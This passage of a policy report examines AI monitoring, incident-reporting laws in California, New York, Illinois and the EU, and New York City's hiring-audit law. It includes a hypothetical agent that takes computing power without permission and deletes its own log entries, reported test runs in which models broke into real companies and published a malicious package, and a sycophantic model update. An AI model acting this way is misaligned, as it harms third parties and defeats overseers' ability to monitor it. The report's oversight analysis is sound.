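When monitoring shows that a system has changed, the company and its auditor have to decide whether earlier findings still hold. Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which findings remain valid only while their conditions hold. For example, an auditor might certify that filters block requests for help with weapons, provided that customers use a certain model version with certain filter settings. The company would tell the auditor about planned changes, and automated monitoring would check for others. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the finding until somebody had reviewed it. Findings could also expire after a fixed time.

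Other industries have similar rules. A company with an information security certificate must keep its controls working between inspections, and an aviation company must get its approval amended if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

But AI developers change their systems far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on which changes are material. If every edit to a chatbot's instructions cancelled a finding, findings would lapse so often that customers would start to ignore them. But a finding that lapsed only when the model was replaced could stay in force while dozens of small edits produced a very different system. One possible rule is to repeat a short set of tests after each change and suspend the finding if the results move by more than an agreed amount. The tests would have to cover whatever the change had affected, which may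 not be obvious in advance.

If users are already in danger, the company can't wait for a new audit and may need to roll the system back to an earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. A rollback is quick if the company has kept the old version and already decided who can order the change. A rollback doesn't help when the cause is outside the system. The pandemic caused the problem with Michigan's sepsis alerts, so Michigan had to switch them off.

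### Who can do the monitoring

Developers can use all of these methods on systems they run themselves. Everyone else has a narrower view.

| Method | Developer | Business using the model | Outside auditor | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Yes, on its own servers | Yes, for its own service | Can inspect logs it is given | Can demand logs where the law allows |
| Classifiers | Yes | Yes, on its own traffic | Can test them with planted examples | Can test them with the company's cooperation |
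| Human review of samples | Yes | Yes | Only with access to conversations | Usually only in an investigation |
| Usage analysis | Yes | Yes, if it has enough users | Can check the method | Can ask for summaries |
| Repeated tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, even as a customer | Yes |
| User reports | Yes | Yes, and may hear first | Can collect its own | Can run a public hotline |
| Agent monitoring | Yes, on its own systems | Yes, on its own systems | Can try to evade the monitors | Can test the monitors by agreement |
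| Re-audit or rollback | Can commission an audit or roll back | Can switch the system off | Can withdraw a finding | Can order changes where the law allows |

The business using a model often knows things that the developer doesn't, such as whether the users are doctors or children, but it may be unable to afford much monitoring. Its staff may also use chatbots through personal accounts, which the business can't see.

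Most of these methods don't work on models that anyone can download. When people run a copy on their own computers, the developer gets no logs, can't screen the conversations and can't roll anything back. Users can also remove any filters that came with the model. One participant in NIST's workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". Businesses that offer an open model to customers can still monitor their own services, and anyone can test the published file. Because that file never changes, updates can't make its test results out of date, but the results may not apply to the many copies that people have retrained.

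### Monitoring duties in European law

The EU will require companies to monitor some AI systems after sale. Article 72 of the AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider must write a monitoring plan, collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The monitoring should be in proportion to the risk.

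The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them. It came into force on July 27, days before the deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from August 2, 2028 to AI embedded in products that EU safety laws already cover. Article 72 will have little practical effect before then.

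Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company also takes on a provider's obligations if it repurposes someone else's AI for a high-risk use. An employer that turned a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants could therefore have to monitor it under Article 72. This addresses one reason findings expire, since the developer may never have tested the chatbot for hiring.

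Article 72 still leaves the monitoring to the provider. A company in Epic's position could collect data for years and keep using a definition that made its product look good, unless a regulator or outside researcher questioned that definition.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models already apply. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. In its safety chapter, signatories promise to monitor the most powerful models after release and check whether the risks are still acceptable. Suggested methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and analysis of logs that protects privacy. Signatories also promise to give independent evaluators free access to help with this monitoring.

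The code comes close to making risk assessments lapse. A signatory has to update its report to the AI Office if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's conclusions. For its most capable models, it normally has to do so at least every six months. The developer makes the first judgement about whether its conclusions still hold, however, while under Brundage and colleagues' proposal an outside auditor would do so. (The duty to tell authorities about serious incidents is separate.)

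### What NIST found

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 72, but NIST has begun to study the subject. Rao and colleagues' report, published in March 2026, draws on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its servers and other infrastructure provide a steady service
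- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it complies with laws and other rules
- what wider effects it has on people

Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. They also said that qualified staff were scarce and that there was little commercial reason to share information about failures. Compared with the published papers, they talked more about how people interact with AI and less about security. This may mean researchers are neglecting problems that practitioners face every day.

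The report describes these difficulties but does not test solutions or recommend actions to companies. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the review covered papers only through June, so the report has little on the more autonomous agents released since. Many of its open questions are still basic, including who should monitor a system, how often, and who has to act on the results.

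An audit can catch problems that monitoring misses. In the sepsis case, a hospital could have monitored the model's scores every day without discovering that Epic's accuracy figures were based on billing codes. An auditor could have asked whether those figures measured the right thing.

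## How incidents are reported outside the company

A company can monitor its systems well and still tell nobody outside what it finds. It then decides alone how serious an incident was, whether to warn the people affected and whether anything has to change. Outsiders can't question those decisions if they don't know the incident happened, and other companies can't learn from it.

Airlines learned from a crash in 1974 that safety warnings need to reach other companies. That October, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington at night misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. The crew reported the incident to United's internal safety programme, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, and all 92 people on board died.

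### One incident, from alert to lesson

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to manage some of its servers. On Monday, March 1, 2027, a monitor finds that two hours of the agent's activity are missing from its log. By noon on Tuesday, engineers know that the agent took extra computing power without permission and deleted the log entries that would have shown this.

The company now has to classify the incident. The laws of California, New York and Illinois require a developer to report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The company's lawyer argues that two hours of extra computing threatened nobody. A safety researcher replies that an agent able to erase evidence of its actions could hide something much worse. If the company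 accepts the lawyer's argument, the public will probably never hear of the incident.

If the researcher wins, the reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on Friday, because both states allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has happened. California allows 15 days from discovery, so that report is due by March 17. The report can be short. It gives the date, a plain description and the reasons the incident qualifies, and the states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

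Meanwhile, the company's engineers save the logs, the agent's instructions and the records of who gave it which permissions. They find that a colleague had let the agent edit its own log to fix a formatting error. State officials must review the company's report, but the reporting rules don't give them the power to inspect the logs.

No agent should be able to alter the record of its own actions. Every developer could use this lesson, but none of the three laws requires the company to publish it. California's next yearly summary, due on January 1, 2028, would combine the incident with any others and leave out the company's name. New York may do better, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state's regulator consider requiring developers to provide more information after an incident.

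### What the laws require

The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) and the Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly. The definition covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
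- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in the way described above.

The EU's AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident", which Sidhu and colleagues describe as based mainly on harm that has already happened. The agent that deleted its log entries harmed nobody, so the deletion would probably not count as one.

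| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Now for general-purpose models; December 2027 at the earliest for high-risk systems |
| What counts | The four events above | The same | The same | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
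| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | High-risk systems: 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise. General-purpose models: "without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | National authorities for high-risk systems; the AI Office for general-purpose models |
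| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | The same from 2028 | The same from 2029 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same as New York | For general-purpose models, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Every frontier developer has to report, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so.

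When a reporting deadline begins matters as much as its length. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) explains that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened, while under New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough. A developer in California could therefore investigate a suspected incident for a month before its 15 days to report began.

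It is also unclear what happens after a report arrives, a point LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* makes about California. Members of the public can also submit reports through the state's portal, but they would first have to know about an incident.

### The tests that reached real companies

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, other developers revealed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during hacking tests. The security firm Irregular had supplied the test environments for Anthropic, Meta and Google and mistakenly left them connected to the internet.

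| Developer | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents | The earliest in April 2026 | July 23–24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January 2026 | August | September |
| Meta, one incident | Not public | Not public | August 5 |
| Google, three companies | May 2026 | July | Mid-September |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found its first three incidents by searching 141,006 test runs. In the incident Anthropic considered most serious, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and broke into that company instead. It took passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real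 systems installed in about an hour. When Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic published quickly once it started looking for incidents, but evidence of the earliest one had been in its records for about three months. Its search also missed some runs. The company found the fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

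Anthropic's first account was also partly wrong. In July the company said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. A short deadline makes such mistakes more likely, which is a good reason for the state laws to let developers amend their reports.

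Meta disclosed much less. It confirmed that a model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems and promised "a full retrospective once we have all the facts" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). The date of the break-in and who noticed it are still not public.

Google disclosed three incidents involving Gemini only after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to Willison (2026). Gemini had guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said it saw no need to tell the public because the model had harmed nobody and had stopped each time it determined that the company was real.

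That may be a fair description of the harm, but it leaves out what other developers could have learned. Three of them relied on the same testing firm, Irregular. If somebody had noticed the January incident and warned the others, Irregular could have checked its environments before the incidents in April and May.

### Which incidents the law covered

California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force, and it probably required none of these reports. Under that law, an unsupervised cyberattack must be reported only if it threatens harm large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophic. No developer reported that anyone was hurt. Anthropic found no attempt by its models to hide their actions, so the law's deception category would not apply to its incidents either. Meta and Google have published too little for outsiders to be sure about theirs.

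The newer laws would not have helped, because a 72-hour deadline makes no difference if the incident doesn't meet the definition. (Separate laws on data breaches may have applied to the companies whose records the models reached.)

EU law is harder to apply. Under the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, developers should report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and at least the worst of Anthropic's cases could count as such breaches. But the AI Act excludes most testing before release, when developers run many of their most dangerous tests.

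### Gaps in definitions, detection and sharing

Sidhu and colleagues find no agreement on whether an event that could have caused harm, but didn't, counts as an incident. The answer can vary even for a single event, as the Meta case shows. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor that uses AI to write up incidents from news reports. The monitor has two entries for this case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the break-in as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) describes it as causing no damage.

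There is also no agreed way to count incidents. Anthropic counted seven test runs as four incidents because four of the runs attacked the same company. Another developer might have reported seven incidents, and a regulator comparing the two totals would think that developer's record was nearly twice as bad.

Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI. Public databases can't fill this gap because they depend largely on news coverage and submitted reports. They could not have included Google's incidents before September unless someone who knew about them had come forward.

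Even when companies report incidents, the information may be hard to combine. The European Commission's template includes a question about what went wrong but leaves the root cause for a later report. The OECD's template includes more questions about causes at the start, including whether people misused the system or relied on it too much. Templates also include a question about when an incident ended, but don't define the end as either when the harm stopped or when the company fixed the system.

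### Lessons from aviation and medical devices

After the TWA crash, the Federal Aviation Administration began collecting reports of mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details, warns airlines and officials about urgent hazards, and puts reports in a public database. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

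The system for medical devices relies more on mandatory reporting. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, usually within 30 days. The agency publishes the reports with the name of the device.

That database has large gaps in its coverage of AI. In 2025 Boris Babic and colleagues studied reports on about 950 medical devices that use AI and found that a few products accounted for nearly all the reports. Many reports lacked basic information. The reporting categories also fit broken parts better than software that slowly becomes less accurate as a hospital's patients change. The devices with no reports may be safe, or their users may not have noticed any errors.

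The state AI laws make reporting compulsory, as the medical system does, and keep the reports confidential, as NASA's aviation system does with pilots' names. Unlike both older systems, they don't create a public database. NASA's approach would be difficult to copy because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone in the field could probably guess which company had written an anonymous report about an unusual incident. NASA's reports also can't be used to measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

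### Whether reporting duties discourage companies from looking

In all three states, the reporting deadline starts only when the developer knows of an incident, so a company that never reads its logs may have nothing to report. A cautious lawyer might have advised Anthropic against searching 141,006 test runs if the company had to report every discovery to the attorney general, as Illinois would require for a reportable incident. California sued OpenAI after the company had published long accounts of its failures, which may make other companies more guarded. However, the state accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so other companies could equally decide to disclose more.

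The worry is reasonable, but no study seems to have measured the effect among AI developers. Companies also have their own reasons to look for incidents, since they need to know what their models can do and may be embarrassed if a victim or journalist finds one first. Google kept quiet when it probably had no duty to report, so removing the duty wouldn't guarantee openness. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed an incident, which suggests that one company's report can make others look harder.

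The law could reduce developers' incentive not to look for incidents by requiring them to monitor dangerous tests and keep the logs. It could also reduce penalties for accidental violations that a company finds and reports promptly, while keeping them high for concealment. Victims should still be able to sue, because reporting an incident doesn't undo the damage to their systems. Near misses could go to a neutral body instead of the attorney general, as aviation near misses go to NASA, with less paperwork than a serious incident requires. Outside auditors could then check a sample of the logs for incidents the company missed or left out.

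## Do required audits produce real scrutiny?

Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028, so nobody knows yet how well such a requirement works. But New York City has enforced a similar rule for automated hiring tools, a simpler kind of AI, since July 2023. Few employers have published audits under it, and those audits often reveal little about whether a tool is fair.

### What New York requires

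New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars an employer from using certain automated tools to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

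As a rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.3 could publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking others.

### The search of 391 employers

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices to applicants, as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024, *Null Compliance*). The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of job.

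A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use an automated tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover the one it uses. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance": outsiders can't tell whether the employer is complying. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

### Why so few employers published audits

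The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives its score half the weight in choosing whom to interview, and splits the rest between experience and education. The other gives all three equal weight. Only the first needs an audit, and applicants can't see the weights an employer uses.

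For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who had worked with New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of these tools until most companies considered theirs exempt.

Weak enforcement made it easier to ignore the law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's first two years of enforcement and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City officials reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential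 problems.

The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to start looking for violations that nobody had complained about. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city cited limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Both work for DCI, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. However, the city's complaints system worked so badly that it was unlikely to produce much evidence of non-compliance.

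Enforcement may be improving. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner at the department responsible for enforcement, who has a bigger budget, more staff and an interest in algorithmic decisions.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fines after a first violation are at most $1,500 per violation per day. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits, only nine were below 0.8, yet auditors said many tools on the market would score below that level. Employers with bad results may have chosen not to publish them.

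### What the impact ratio misses

Gerchick and colleagues found less flattering results in a larger collection of audits. Of the 116 audits they found that had been published by November 2024, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier count, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios. The law therefore did make some bad results public, which is an argument in its favour.

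The good results are harder to trust because the required calculation can miss disparities in who gets an interview. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women did so. The impact ratio is 1, meaning the two rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's.

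Missing data can also change the result. In the first example, suppose the tool rejected 20 more applicants, who hadn't stated their sex. If they were all women, the tool selected 40 of 120 women, and their impact ratio was 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Under the most pessimistic assumption about who those people were, 70% of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.8. Under a more realistic assumption, the figure was 28%.

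In small groups, a single selection can also change the ratio substantially. In one of the city's own worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading numbers, but the audit may then not protect those groups at all.

Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and the city set no requirements for it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on randomly generated scores. Random scores have about the same average for every group, so such an audit would usually make a tool look fair, no matter how biased it was.

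### Would audits of frontier developers share these faults?

Audits of frontier developers should avoid some of these problems, but they could make others worse. The schemes differ mainly in whom they cover, what the auditor measures, who sees the result and what happens after the audit.

| | New York hiring audits | Illinois audits from 2028 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Depends on how much weight the employer says it gives the tool | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Six companies that signed |
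| Standard | A formula with no pass mark | The law and the developer's own safety framework | Whether controls work as the company intended |
| Who sees the result | Anyone who can find the summary | The public, in summary and with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| After a bad finding | No duty to act | Possible fines if the developer broke the law | The committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

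New York employers can avoid the audit by describing their hiring process differently. Frontier developers will find it much harder to claim that a law doesn't cover them, because Illinois uses the size of the model and the company's revenue, which officials can check, and there are few enough developers for a missing audit to be obvious. But the developer also writes the framework that the auditor checks, so it could pass an audit by making fewer promises.

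Frontier auditors should also have less trouble getting data. In New York, the makers of hiring tools often held the records but had no duty to share them, since the law applied only to employers. Frontier developers hold their own records, and the Illinois law requires them to give auditors the materials they need. The data could still be cherry-picked. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it would be "very easy" to choose a client's data to produce "stellar results".

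The lack of an agreed standard is likely to be a bigger problem for frontier audits. New York gave auditors a formula but left them to decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. A frontier auditor has to make all those choices without a formula. Gerchick and colleagues could compare ratios from different audits, but it would be much harder to compare two auditors' opinions that a developer had "substantially complied" with its framework.

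Government officials also have to understand the reports. New York officials missed most of the potential problems in fairly simple audits of hiring tools. An audit of a frontier developer could run to hundreds of pages on security, model behaviour and management. Officials would have to recognise a serious weakness in it without a numerical threshold like 0.8 to check against.

### Costs and the supply of auditors

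Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more, which should not be a serious obstacle for the largest developers. A developer's engineers also have to give interviews, find records and check the report for secrets, and losing that time may matter more to the developer than the fee.

Finding people to do the work will probably be harder. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. Machine learning researchers, for example, might study a model's training in detail without noticing that its test environment could reach the internet, which was the problem that mattered in July 2026. A network security specialist would be more likely to notice it.

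Chiodo's rule may be too strict, since one person can understand several jobs, and an auditor can check whether a system's alarms work without being able to build the system. But even a relaxed version would require many auditors. If a developer's work involved ten specialisms and each auditor covered two, a team would need at least five people. Auditing six companies at the same time would take 30, nearly as many as METR's entire staff of about 35. Many of those auditors could earn more by working for a developer.

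The New York market suggests that a few auditors can dominate even when the work is much simpler. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors, and three of them produced more than half of the reports. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed found advising companies on AI more profitable than helping them with audits, so demand for audits may not produce many dedicated auditors.

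This shortage is a reason to set audit deadlines carefully. If the law requires an audit by a certain date and there aren't enough qualified auditors, companies will hire whoever is available or ask for less extensive audits. California's planned register could show who is allowed to audit, but it won't increase the number of qualified auditors. Starting with the riskiest developers and spreading audits through the year would make better use of the auditors available.

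### Do audit requirements favour large companies?

Critics worry that the fixed costs of audits will protect large developers from competition. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 20% for a start-up that earns $5 million. The start-up would also have to take engineers away from building its product.

The usual reply is that the law can exempt small companies, as Illinois does. This mostly answers the objection about direct costs, because a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold can afford an audit. But exempt companies could still be affected. If banks and hospitals started requiring audited models, a start-up might have to buy an audit that the law didn't require. It would then compete with Google and OpenAI for the same few auditors, who could raise their prices.

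Exempting companies with little revenue also creates a safety risk, since they can still build dangerous models. A threshold based on computing power alone would cover more of these companies but place a heavier burden on start-ups. Public funding for start-ups' audits might be better than choosing between the two.

New York has no exemption for small employers, but it lets employers that use the same tool share an audit. Each must contribute its own data unless it has never used the tool before. Sharing cuts costs, but Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. Start-ups that build on another company's model could also save money by relying on the developer's audit, but that audit wouldn't cover the tools and instructions the start-ups had added.

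Nobody can yet measure how required audits affect competition between frontier developers, because the first ones haven't happened. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, perhaps because they expect it to hold back smaller rivals or because they think audits are needed, but their support is weak evidence for either explanation.

### How an empty audit does harm

A bad audit can be worse than none if people trust it. A hospital that knows nobody has checked an AI agent may test it carefully before giving it access to patients' records. If the developer advertises that the agent "passed an independent audit", the hospital may skip those tests, even though the audit might have covered only whether the model refuses dangerous questions.

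In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit didn't appear to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

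There is no evidence that these claims misled many job seekers, and Wright and colleagues' students struggled even to find the audits. Employers choosing a tool are more likely to have seen the vendor's claims. Judges and regulators could also be misled if they treated an audit as proof that a company had been careful.

Clear reports would reduce this danger. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the rules an auditor uses to reach an overall verdict. A frontier auditor should also state the scope, the assurance level and any missing evidence beside the verdict, where customers will see them. Regulators could then forbid developers to advertise the verdict without this information.
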